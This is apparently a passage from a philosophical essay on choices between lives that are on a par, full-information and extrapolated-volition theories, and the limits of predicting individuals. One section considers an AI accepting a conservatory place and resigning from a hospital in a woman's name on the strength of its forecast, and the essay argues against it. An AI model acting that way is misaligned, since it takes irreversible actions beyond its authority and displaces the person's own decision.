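Line 2 assumes there is such a thing as giving Ana all the information. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. J. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how we present them, and that no single way of presenting them is the ideal one. For example, if Ana looks after ten patients a shift, two hundred shifts a year, for forty years, she will have taken charge of a patient eighty thousand times. Described that way, nursing seems to count for far more than a shelf of quartets. A recording of the slow movement she would write at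 fifty might have the opposite effect, and so might a film of an ordinary Tuesday night on the ward.

One could show Ana all of these, but then someone has to decide how much of each to show, and in what order. Order matters even more if she can only learn what a life is like by living it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is unworkable to define a person's good by what she would prefer if fully informed. Gwern's online essay *Against utilitarianism* describes two ways Sobel considered that one person might come to know several lives. She could live them one after another, or live each without remembering the others.

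If Ana spends forty years nursing and then forty composing, she composes as someone who remembers thousands of patients, so she doesn't find out what composing would have been like if she had never met them. Reversing the order creates the same problem for nursing. If she forgets each life before starting the next, neither affects the other, but the nurse and the composer then give different verdicts. If she recovers all her memories at the end, she still needs a standard for comparing the lives, and we have no reason to think that two sets of memories would supply one.

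Gwern objects that Sobel's argument seems to require a way of judging lives that never errs, which no method of judging anything could achieve in every possible case. A defender of full information could accept that the judge will sometimes contradict herself. Stephen Campbell, whose 2006 thesis Gwern's essay describes, proposed comparing lives in pairs, with points to break ties, and was content with a rough ranking, like our rankings of ice cream.

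These replies are enough for most pairs of lives, including S and the jingle-writing life, but not for S and M. The nurse and the composer disagree systematically, each ranking her own life first, so a defender who tolerates errors would still have to say which of them has made one.

Another difficulty is that full information might remove the problem instead of solving it. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ana has to choose because she has only about forty working years. A version of her who had already lived both lives would be advising her on a choice that she herself did not have to make, and might no longer understand why anyone would want to give herself entirely to one thing.

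Rosati's examples in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) are close to Ana's case. They are choices between a religious and a secular life, between the arts and business, and between a life that draws on the intellect and one that draws on empathy. She asks how we are to compare what we would love and hate as each of the people we would become. In a review of the article, Norlin (1995) reports Rosati's argument that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. Rosati concludes that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority over us.

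She also objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideal of herself. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals can count among her motives, so full information can help her decide what kind of person to be. He also argues that someone with enough memory could appreciate very different outlooks. This is a reasonable defence, but if we count Ana's ideals among her motives, we have to count both, and if she appreciates both outlooks perfectly, she is a better-informed version of the person who was torn between them.

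### Starting on the ward or at the piano

We can use the model of permissible weights to show how an extrapolation might depend on what Ana experiences first. S scores 3 + 5*w* and M scores 8 − 5*w*, where *w* is the weight she gives to service. Suppose an AI predicts how she would develop month by month, under these invented assumptions:

- She starts with *w* at 0.5, so S and M both score 5.5.
- A month of nursing raises *w* by 0.02, up to a limit of 0.6.
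- A month of composing lowers *w* by 0.02, down to a limit of 0.4.
- After each month, she spends the next one on whichever life she now ranks higher.

| Months | First month on the ward: *w* | S, M | First month composing: *w* | S, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.5, 5.5 | 0.50 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 5.6, 5.4 | 0.48 | 5.4, 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 5.8, 5.2 | 0.44 | 5.2, 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 6.0, 5.0 | 0.40 | 5.0, 6.0 |

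After one month she slightly prefers what she has just been doing, so she asks for more of it and comes to prefer it more. Within five months she has become either the nurse or the composer, depending entirely on what she did in the first month. Neither the nurse nor the composer has made a mistake or learned anything false. Each endorses her own outlook, so each would say the process went well.

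Carlsmith gives an everyday example of this sort of path. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. You move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and begin spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you would have ended up with different values. He thinks that even if an extrapolation eventually included every book and every experience, the result might still depend on their order.

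Even in this simple model, order matters only when Ana starts close to the middle. If she had started with *w* at 0.53, a month of composing would have lowered it only to 0.51. She would still have ranked S higher and gone back to the ward, so both orders would have ended in nursing. The AI would then have found a real leaning in her present values, too strong for a single month to reverse.

The AI also had to start Ana at exactly 0.5. She has no exact weight, and at 0.5 she would rank S+ above M, which she does not. A designer could try to avoid the problem by having her alternate months of each life. If the effects are as above, *w* returns to 0.5 after every pair of months, and the AI would report that the lives are equally good, which Ana denies. Suppose instead that a month of composing lowers *w* by only 0.01, perhaps because it takes longer to become absorbed in music. After eight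 months of each, *w* would be 0.58 and nursing would be well ahead, at 5.9 to 5.1. A designer who thought fairness required equal effects rather than equal time would give her two months of composing for every month of nursing, and would get a different answer.

Taking small steps and asking Ana to approve each one also doesn't help, because she would approve every step in the table, on either path.

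### Counting the runs

If the AI repeats the prediction a hundred times, tossing a coin each time to decide how the first month is spent, about fifty runs will end in nursing and fifty in music. Few people would take this to show that either life is better.

Now suppose the AI starts each run from a random day in Ana's working week, and lets the first month continue whatever she was doing that day. She spends four days on the ward and one composing, so about eighty runs end in nursing and twenty in music. Neither the two lives nor Ana's values have changed, so the majority reflects her rota. If the AI started each run from a random day of her summer holiday, when she mostly composes, eighty runs might end in music.

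A majority can be good evidence under other conditions. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a large jury's majority verdict is very likely to be right. Suppose one life is better for Ana, each run finds it with probability 0.6, and we begin with no idea which life it is. If eight runs out of ten favour music, the odds that music is better rise to about eleven to one. With eighty out of a hundred, the odds would be more than thirty billion to one. An even split would leave the odds unchanged, however many runs there were.

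These figures assume that one life is better and that the results of the runs depend on which one it is. In the rota example, the results depend only on the starting day. Repeating the runs would not reveal this problem. The AI would have to change the starting day, the order or the presentation and check whether the majority held. The majority in the story of the grandmother's letters would hold under these changes.

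Someone who thinks that a person's extrapolated wants *make* a life good for her might reply that there is no further fact for the runs to track, so the eighty settle the matter. But we then need to know how large a majority makes a life better, and why 51 runs would be enough or too few. Yudkowsky, writing about agreement among people's volitions, said that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. Likewise, in Ana's runs, twenty composers who were sure of themselves might outweigh eighty nurses who missed their music. We would have to compare how strongly the two groups feel, and we have no common scale for that, just as we had none for the scores of the nurse and the composer.

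### Choosing how to extrapolate

If one way of extrapolating Ana were correct, it would determine the right starting day and the right order of experiences. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for such a procedure: the facts, the person's actual attitudes, and her idealised attitudes.

Facts alone do not seem to single out one endpoint. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealised self has to know everything, it must read the novel, and it will then regard egoism as an insight. To him now, the change looks more like brainwashing. He can predict the result exactly and still not know whether the idealisation should include reading the novel.

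The second possibility is to let the person choose. Yudkowsky's formula asks for a volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so Ana could say how she wants the AI to proceed. But her wishes about this may conflict too, along the same lines as her two ideals. Her admiration for devotion to the sick may lead her to think that people find out what matters among those who need them, and that a long retreat makes a person selfish. Her admiration for composers may lead her to think that people find out what matters alone and undisturbed, and that someone surrounded by need will never notice anything else. An extrapolation designed on the first view would probably end in nursing, and one designed on the second in music. Ana could ask the AI to extrapolate which procedure she would want, but it would need a procedure for that too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees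 about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system.

He adds that Ana's present wishes about procedure might be mistaken, and that she could reasonably reject a procedure because of where it led. For example, if she learned that the retreat would make her stop caring about patients, she might count that against it.

We can't identify the right procedure by asking which one she would choose after idealisation, because this condition is too easy to meet. In the example of the ward and the piano, the person she becomes at either endpoint approves of the path that led there. Carlsmith points out that someone could be brainwashed into wanting only paperclips and into seeing the brainwashing as enlightenment. If we add more checks, we can always ask whether those need checking too, and he finds no natural place to stop.

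Yudkowsky meant his procedure only as a starting point, which could rewrite itself once it had worked out what people would prefer. This makes sense if most reasonable starting points lead to the same place. Otherwise the choice of starting point matters a great deal, and he acknowledged that the programmers make it. He also allowed for more than one outcome for a single person. Fred, who comes from a people that has never heard of AI, would need years of education before he could write the code for a friendly one. Yudkowsky thought that the Freds in different branches of the quantum universe would probably write different AIs, and asked whether today's Fred would recognise any of them. On moral questions more generally, he thought it unlikely that there was a single unifying theory for everyone to find, and wrote that without one we would have to find the answer "by making the decision".

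Yudkowsky saw that the clause about being more the people we wished we were can increase spread, and the online essay *CEV* makes a similar point about groups. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may behave much alike from day to day, but they would design very different universes, and the clause appeals to these distant ideals. The essay therefore recommends combining people's wishes before extrapolating them. In Ana's case, the nurse and the composer would agree about most of what to do in an ordinary week. If the AI combined her ideals first, it would probably arrive at some mixture of nursing and composing, which she has already considered. If it extrapolated them first, it would get two women, each wanting a whole life for her own work.

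Carlsmith grants that idealised selves may agree about a lot even if they do not converge. He doubts that many of his own would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and thinks this is a good reason not to. Similarly, both of Ana's later selves prefer S+ to S. But he denies that any of these selves settles what a person should value. He argues that a person who always defers to an idealised self never gets an answer, because the idealised self has to choose as well. If Ana had full information and asked what she should do, the answer "whatever you would do with full information" would tell her nothing. She would already be in that position, and would have to choose without consulting a better-informed version of herself.

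Carlsmith concludes that people must actively create themselves, borrowing the contrast between "passive" and "active" from Chang. His claim is broader than hers because she lets given reasons come first, while he thinks people have to make creative choices throughout, including about which books, experiences and advisers to trust. He says he has not fully worked out the view.

He also thinks that a person may reject her idealised self even if every procedure leads to the same one. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that he was free to reject such a self. This is plausible about Voldemort, but less so about the letters. Ana could read them, accept what they say and still try to live up to a grandmother who never existed, but it would be strange to call this creating herself, because she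 would be ignoring a mistake she had already admitted.

### What there is to find

The four explanations of Ana's difficulty differ over what an extrapolation could discover, even if it were perfectly accurate.

| If the explanation is | What there is to discover about S and M | What more knowledge and thought could do | Why runs might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Which life is better | Settle the question, if the missing truth is within reach | Some runs are wrong |
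| Vagueness | That neither is definitely better | Map the borderline, but not remove it | They make "a better life for her" precise in different ways |
| Incomparability | That no comparison between them holds | Rule out an option that is worse than another on offer, as S is when S+ is available | They select different eligible lives |
| Parity | That they are comparable and neither is better | Rule out worse options, and show that either life is open to her | They commit, or drift, in different directions |

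Only under ignorance is one life better in a way the person could still discover. The table also shows that a split among a person's informed selves doesn't reveal its explanation, since a fifty-fifty split is possible on every row. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggested that two lives are incomparable if some of a person's informed selves recommend one and some the other. The same commenter thought that a theory of a person's good need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of "bald" need not classify every head, but that analogy fits vagueness better than incomparability.

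The AI could learn more by extending the runs and seeing how the split changes. If ignorance is the explanation and the missing truth is within reach, the runs should agree more as each Ana has more time to learn and think. If the split is still even after fifty years instead of one, ignorance becomes less likely, although a truth that nobody could reach would produce the same result. Growing agreement would also be ambiguous, because something like the stronger effect of months on the ward might be moving all the runs the same way. The agreement would be more convincing if it survived changes in the order and presentation, and if the runs turned up something that the present Ana would accept as a reason, as she would accept the letters.

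## Whether a predicted commitment counts as the person's own

Suppose the runs do agree. The AI varies the starting day, the order of Ana's experiences and the way it presents the facts, and every run still ends with Ana committing to music. No run turns up anything like the grandmother's letters. In each one Ana learns a good deal, still judges that neither life is better, and then puts her will behind the music she could write. Someone might argue that the AI need not wait for her:

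1. There is a fact about which life Ana would commit to.
2. A system could know this fact.
3. What she would commit to already settles which life is best for her.
4. So the system may act on it before she commits.

Acting on it might mean accepting a place at a conservatory in her name and giving notice to the hospital.

### Is there a fact about what she would do?

In the sixteenth century, theologians argued over claims about what people would freely do in situations they never face. In the first book of Samuel, David is hiding in the town of Keilah and asks God whether the townspeople will hand him over to Saul. God answers that they will, so David leaves, and they never get the chance. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every free creature would do in any situation. Robert Adams objected in 1977 that it is hard to see what could make such claims true. The townspeople never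 faced the choice, and if they would have acted freely, neither their character nor their situation guaranteed what they would do. Adams allowed that they would *probably* have handed David over, and knowing that would have been enough for David to decide to leave.

The same puzzle arises with a coin that nobody tosses. On David Lewis's theory, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. On Robert Stalnaker's, it would have landed one way or the other, but nothing determines which. Lewis treats the two outcomes much as Chang treats S and M, and Stalnaker treats them much as Broome does.

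If every run ends in music, Ana is not much like the coin. But a finite number of runs cannot show that she would certainly choose music. If each run had a 3% chance of ending in nursing, a hundred runs would still all end in music about one time in twenty. Yudkowsky made a related point about humankind, writing that quantum uncertainty may leave no definite answer even in principle, and that an AI should work with a range of possibilities. The argument can use a safer version of line 1, "Ana would almost certainly commit to music."

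Chang can accept this version. In *Hard Choices*, she claims that people are free to determine what they have most reason to do, but "not necessarily in the sense of being first causes". Even if Ana's oldest friend was sure for years that Ana would end up composing, the decision is still Ana's when she makes it.

But line 1 is a forecast only while the AI waits, when anyone can check it by seeing what Ana does. Once the AI has given notice to the hospital, line 1 becomes a claim about what she would have done, which nobody can check.

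### How well can a system predict one person?

The best simulations of individuals so far rely on long interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the same people filled in surveys. In the current version of the study, the researchers gave this material to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and had it answer other questions as each person would. On questions from the General Social Survey, which covers matters such as politics, religion and family, the simulations matched the person's answer 72.8% of the time. The people themselves repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time.

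The simulations did much worse at predicting what people would do with real money. Participants played five economic games, including one where they decided how much to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average for everyone would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices shifted by 0.21 between the two sessions. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves without showing how their values turn into behaviour. That is a worry in Ana's case, since most of what she could tell an interviewer about her two ideals is about how she understands herself.

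Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's responses and the twin's was only 0.20. By a separate measure of accuracy, the twins did no better than simulations given only 14 facts about the person, such as age, education and income. Park and colleagues checked their own simulations for this problem. The simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a generic simulated respondent 64% of the time, so they captured something individual. Park and colleagues used a newer model but also asked different questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar situations.

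Having a child is closer to a life commitment than any survey answer is. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The best model based on survey data found 66% of the people who did, and 91% of the people it picked out had a child. Its score was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the two rates. A model that used only people's stated intentions about having children scored 0.64, and two of the better models performed substantially worse when the organisers removed those intentions from their data. The best model based on government records scored 0.59, although it learned from about four million people.

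Chance accounts for part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conceiving and carrying a child, and estimated that even an ideal model of the survey data would score between 0.86 and 0.94. For Ana, it matters more that the most useful evidence in the Dutch competition was what people planned to do. She has no plan, so a system would have to predict her without that evidence.

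People may not keep to a plan even when they announce it. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) reports an experiment by Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues in which the language model GPT-5 predicted players' moves in three games from what they had told each other beforehand. GPT-5 predicted better than human forecasters on average, but it was much less accurate about players who defected than about those who cooperated.

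Researchers have also tried to predict the course of whole lives. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given someone's life up to some point, the model got the type of the next event right 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as any older method. A correct answer could be as broad as "changes occupation", which would not tell us whether Ana had left nursing for music or banking. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data on children up to the age of nine to predict 484 outcomes at fifteen. For the median outcome, the models accounted for only about 3% of the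 variation between families. They did best on outcomes that depend heavily on earlier circumstances, such as a teenager's height and whether the parents were married.

None of these studies selected people who faced a hard choice. A better test would find several hundred people who judge that neither of two careers is better, record a forecast for each person, and check a few years later which career they chose. Even that would measure choices and not commitments, because someone who drifts into music can end up at the same conservatory as someone who commits to it. So line 2 is not true of any present system. It could become true, though, and the AI that Yudkowsky imagined would be far more capable than these models. The rest of the argument therefore needs an answer that holds even if the forecast is perfect.

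### A forecast of a reason

If Chang is right that committing creates a reason, then a forecast that Ana will commit is only a forecast that she will have that reason. Similarly, even if everyone knows that you will promise tomorrow to water your neighbour's plants, you are not yet obliged to water them. Until Ana commits to one of the lives, only her given reasons determine how S and M compare.

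The AI's action might even prevent the reason from existing. Suppose Ana would have committed to music on Friday, but the AI gives notice to the hospital on Monday. On Monday she has no will-based reason to compose, and she may no longer make the Friday commitment that would have given her one. She might commit to music later, at the conservatory, but that would give her a reason only from then on. If the AI had moved her to a better ward instead, she might have committed to nursing there.

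A defender of the argument can reply that reasons we can foresee matter before we have them. If you will be hungry at noon, you have a reason to pack lunch at eight. This reply does justify some things the AI might do, such as asking the conservatory to hold a place, because Ana will probably have a use for it. But giving notice to the hospital is different from packing lunch, because it takes the place of Ana's own decision to leave.

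Line 3 is more plausible if what is good for Ana is whatever a better-informed Ana would want for her. On an adviser theory like Railton's, nothing has to happen before M can be good for her, just as Fred wants the box with the diamond before he learns which one it is. The theory also explains how a life could be good for someone who never chooses it. But the runs are a problem for the theory, because in each of them the well-informed Ana judges that neither life is better and then commits. If the theory relies on her judgment, neither life is better for her, but if it relies on her commitment, it implies that she saw some advantage in music, which she denies.

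People can choose predictably without having a reason, so Ana may not have seen one even though the runs all come out the same way. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that they had asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned its position. A system that used this pattern could have predicted their choices fairly well, even though the stockings on the right were no better. Ana's commitment to music might likewise be predictable because of some feature of her temperament that she would not count as a reason.

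### Consent she never gave

The step to line 4 needs more than a fact about Ana's good, because people don't generally have permission to do whatever is best for someone else. Ronald Dworkin's 1973 essay *The Original Position* gives a reason to doubt that Ana's hypothetical consent would fill this gap. Dworkin was responding to John Rawls, who had argued that just principles are those people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker sort of contract but "no contract at all". He might have accepted $100 for a painting if offered it on Monday, before he learned that the painting was valuable, but that is no reason to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

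Ana's case differs from the painting, because the Ana in the runs knows more than the real one, whereas Dworkin knew less on Monday than on Wednesday. Dworkin's poker example is closer. Two players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other refuses because he is winning. The first could naturally reply that the other would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it beforehand. Dworkin thought this reply was a way of pointing out that throwing in the hand is obviously fair, which one could have said without mentioning any agreement, and that it did not hold the winning player to an agreement he never made.

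If hypothetical consent works that way, it cannot help the AI. "She would agree to it" would have to point to an independent reason to choose music over nursing, and Ana's given reasons don't favour either. But Dworkin's argument is about justice, and a reader may doubt that hypothetical consent always depends on an independent reason. The most serious counterexamples come from medicine.

### Patients who cannot decide

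When a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask the family what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed the studies and found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly only about 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler defended a "patient preference predictor", which would use surveys to estimate what people similar to the patient want in the same situation. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personal version in 2024, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writings and past decisions.

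Some philosophers object to acting on such predictions even if they are accurate. Nathaniel Sharadin compared a prediction from group statistics to convicting a defendant merely because most people in a crowd were guilty. A personalized prediction avoids much of this objection because it relies on evidence about the patient. Stephen John argued that respecting a patient's autonomy involves more than matching the choice she would have made. Wendler, E. J. Jardas and David Wasserman later replied that such objections are no reason to reject a predictor.

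I think the defenders are right about unconscious patients. Someone has to decide, and the alternatives to a good prediction are a worse prediction or the doctor's own preference. This holds even in a hard case. Suppose one treatment would give a patient more months in hospital, another would give him fewer months at home, and the two are on a par for him. If the predictor shows that he would have gone home, his doctors should probably send him home. They can truthfully tell his family that he would have chosen this. They cannot say that he had most reason to choose it, because he never committed to it, but the prediction gives them a good way to choose between the treatments when he cannot.

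In the medical cases, a forecast stands in for a patient's decision because he can no longer make one. Ana can break her own tie, and the AI can ask her, so those cases don't support line 4. A more accurate forecast would not change this.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose Ana is walking in the mountains, out of reach, and the conservatory needs an answer by Friday. A friend who knows her well accepts the place, and Ana can turn it down when she gets back. Most people would thank the friend. They would feel differently if the friend had also resigned from the hospital for her, because Ana would come home to a decision she could not easily undo. People often act on each other's predictable choices, for example by ordering coffee for someone who is running late, and this is usually harmless because a mistake is easy to correct.

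### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky did not think a powerful system should always defer to a person's decisions. He imagined giving Fred a genie that would try to explain why a wish was dangerous but would grant it anyway once Fred told it to stop answering back. He saw little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him such a genie and shooting him. If the runs showed that the conservatory would drive Ana to despair, keeping that from her would be a poor way to respect her.

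Neither music nor nursing would be a disaster for Ana, but ignoring a reliable forecast can still leave her worse off. Suppose the runs also show that, left alone, she will not commit to music until she is forty. She will then have ten fewer years to write in than if she had started at thirty, and she might find out about the forecast and ask why nobody told her. If starting at thirty would have been better for her, the AI's silence will have left her worse off, even though neither she nor the AI will have chosen the wrong ideal. This is a good argument for telling her, but a much weaker one for acting without telling her.

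### Telling Ana the forecast

Once the AI tells Ana its prediction, she may behave differently from the Ana in the runs, who wasn't told one. The AI also has to predict how she will react to being told, which depends on what she is like.

| How Ana reacts | If the AI announces music | If the AI announces nursing | Which announcement comes true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores it | She commits to music | She commits to music | Music |
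| She defies it | She commits to nursing | She commits to music | Neither |
| She follows it | She commits to music | She commits to nursing | Either |

Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studied this problem in 1954 for published predictions such as election forecasts. They showed that an accurate announcement exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the announcement. Let *p* be the probability of music that the AI announces, and *c*(*p*) the probability that Ana then commits to music. The announcement is accurate if *c*(*p*) = *p*. If Ana is defiant, with *c*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the only accurate announcement is 50%, which would be of little use to her.

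The case where Ana follows the forecast is more worrying. Both announcements would come true, so the AI can't choose between them based on accuracy, and whichever it makes will decide her life. The earlier runs don't help, because they show what she does when nobody tells her anything. She would also be likely to think, mistakenly, that the AI had discovered which life was hers.

Yudkowsky warned against relying on extrapolation in this way, writing that people cannot ask their volitions for an answer if that is "the only answering procedure we know". If Ana resolves to do whatever the AI predicts, the AI can find nothing in her to predict except that resolution. Carlsmith raises a similar objection to always deferring to an idealised self. Yudkowsky also guessed that it would harm humanity if the AI argued with people or even showed them its reasoning, and he thought people should invent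 their own philosophies. He did not feel obliged to change his opinions to match an extrapolation of humankind, and wrote that he needed to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote".

He was writing about humankind, and his remarks have mixed implications for Ana. He also thought it silly, and even harmful, to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because that means resisting where one would otherwise have gone. This makes sense for Fred and the diamond, but less sense if Ana hears "music" and starts arguing for nursing, because nursing was just as open to her and she isn't rejecting a good answer for a bad one.

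If the AI stays silent, it avoids steering her, but she may not begin composing until she is forty. To influence her less than full disclosure would, it could tell her only part of what it knows, such as that in every run she eventually commits to one of the lives and wishes she had done so earlier. This would still push her towards deciding, but it would not tell her which life to choose.

### A simulation that commits

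A defender of the argument might say that the AI is acting on a commitment Ana has already made. If a run reproduces her in enough detail, then someone in it sat at the piano, thought about both lives and put her will behind music.

Whether a prediction involves anyone making a commitment depends on how the prediction is made. Yudkowsky pointed out that he could imagine people and roughly predict their behavior without creating new people in his imagination. Ana's friend does the same when she predicts that Ana will choose music. Nobody in the friend's head commits to anything, and nobody in a statistical model does either, however accurate the model is. Such forecasts give Ana no will-based reason.

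If the run is so detailed that someone in it really commits, that person has a will of her own. On Chang's theory, her commitment gives her a reason to compose but gives Ana none, because one person's commitment gives no reason to another. The simulated woman has all of Ana's memories up to the moment the run began, but she is a different person because their lives have diverged since then. If she had promised to play at a wedding, Ana would not be breaking a promise by staying at home.

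Detailed simulations would also raise a moral problem, because the AI would create a person each time and end her life, or at least her world, when the simulation stopped. Yudkowsky worried that ruling out such simulations might bias the extrapolation or make some decisions impossible to predict. He had no solution in 2004.

The AI might try to give Ana the commitment by copying the simulated woman's memories into her. Ana would then remember an evening at the piano and a decision to compose. But people can withdraw their commitments, and she would still have to decide whether to stand by this one.

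## How a machine could handle a choice between options on a par

Even if nobody else can make Ana's commitment, a machine can help by showing her what kind of choice she has. To do that, it has to recognise when options are on a par. Most machines that make or recommend decisions can't, because their designers build them to find the option with the highest score.

### One score for each life

An *objective function* combines everything that matters about an outcome into a single number, and engineers train a system by adjusting it to make that number as high as possible. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if Chang is right about parity, no such function can always represent what a person values.

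No scoring of S, S+ and M fits all three of Ana's judgments, however much information goes into it. If a machine gives S and M different numbers, it ranks two lives that she doesn't rank. If it gives them the same number, it has to put S+ above M, because S+ is better than S. But Ana denies that S+ is better than M, as in the small-improvement argument.

The machine can't avoid this problem by learning the scores from people's choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines start out uncertain about human values and learn about them by observing what people choose. Researchers often assume that people choose a little randomly, with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of an option's score. Suppose that of a hundred nurses in Ana's position, fifty chose S and fifty chose M. The machine will give S and M equal scores. If better staffing adds half a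 point to S, the machine will then predict that about 62 of the next hundred nurses will choose S+ over M. But if the lives are on a par, the split may stay at fifty-fifty. The machine could correct its prediction by deciding that better staffing adds nothing to the score, but it would then wrongly rate S+ as no better than S.

Goodman adds that a rational person's preferences may not be settled until she chooses, so there may be no complete set of scores to learn. Chang wrote in the New Statesman in 2021 that people create their value commitments as they choose, and that watching their behaviour won't reveal exactly what those commitments are. Ana's resignation letter would look the same to the machine whether she had preferred music all along, drifted into it or committed to it.

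Goodman concludes that there are hard limits on what AI can do because a problem has to be stated mathematically before AI can solve it. This overstates what parity shows. One number per life isn't enough, but two numbers and a range of weights reproduced Ana's judgments earlier, and a computer can easily do that arithmetic. The argument about scores is therefore an objection only to the common design that gives each option a single score. Goodman's separate claim that only people can commit does not depend on how a machine represents the options.

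### Listing the undominated options

Engineers who don't want to fix the weights in advance often use *Pareto optimisation*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and the machine discards all dominated options. The philosopher Kangyu Wang gives an example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States and plotted them by total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, among other things. They could then rule out the dominated policies, and they left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

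For Ana, the method discards S when S+ is available, but it also keeps options that nobody in her position would consider. One is a life H, in which she moves to a remote cabin, sees no patients and composes slightly more than she would in M. On the scales used before, S scores 8 for service and 3 for creation, S+ scores 9 and 3, M scores 3 and 8, and H scores 0 and 8.2. No other life dominates H, because none has a higher creation score, so a list of undominated options would include H alongside M and S+, even though H is worse than S, S+ and M at every weight Ana might reasonably use.

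Wang makes the same point with a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, since only one includes cake, but it is not a hard choice. He also points out that equally good options can both be undominated. If 0.5 were the only correct weight for service, S and M would be exactly equal, and the machine could not distinguish this from parity by checking for dominance.

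A list of considerations does not determine what the machine should do. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that such a list only postpones the difficulty, because a system that has to act must still weight the considerations, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person.

### A panel of scores

Wang calls a machine's inability to recognise hard choices the *Identification Problem*. The *Resolution Problem* is that a machine that did recognise one could not settle it as people can, by deliberating until they have a preference. He thinks the Identification Problem is easier, and suggests giving the machine several scoring models with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the machine prefers that option. Otherwise, it flags the choice as hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compared a divided mind to a jury in which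 each juror holds one permissible ranking.

Suppose Ana's machine has five models, which weight service at 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The table compares their results with those of the simpler methods.

| Method | S and M | S+ and M | H and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, with service at 0.5 | Equally good | S+ is better | M is better |
| Checking for dominance | Neither dominates | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |
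| Five scores, from 0.4 to 0.6 | They disagree | They disagree | M is better |

Only the panel agrees with Ana about all three pairs. It also ranks S+ above S unanimously, so it passes the small-improvement test.

The panel's verdicts depend on who chooses the weights. If an engineer thought 0.46 to 0.54 was a reasonable range, the models would still rank S and M differently, but they would all rank S+ above M. The machine would then tell Ana that better staffing had settled the matter. It would be better to work out the range from her own comparisons. If a nursing life seems better to her than M only once its service score passes about 10.5, and worse only when it falls below about 6.3, her weights must run from 0.4 to 0.6. But people can rarely be so exact about their lives, and if the machine asked for exact answers, Ana would probably make up numbers to be helpful.

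A disagreement among the models doesn't show why the choice is hard, just as a split among Ana's extrapolated selves doesn't. Wang distinguishes his proposal from methods that assume a single correct weight, but the difference is in how we interpret the models, not in what they output. He doesn't claim that his method detects parity specifically, since his category of hard choices is wider than Chang's. He also leaves open whether engineers could build such a system at reasonable cost.

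### Systems that can talk about hard choices

Wang complains that neither Goodman nor Chang has dealt with language models. If Ana describes her situation to a good chatbot, it will probably reply that the choice is hard and list what is attractive about each life. Wang doesn't count this as recognising a hard choice, because he thinks the model is predicting what someone weighing Ana's options would write, not weighing them itself. Giving each answer a probability of about a half isn't enough either, since that could also result from uncertainty or from the options being equal.

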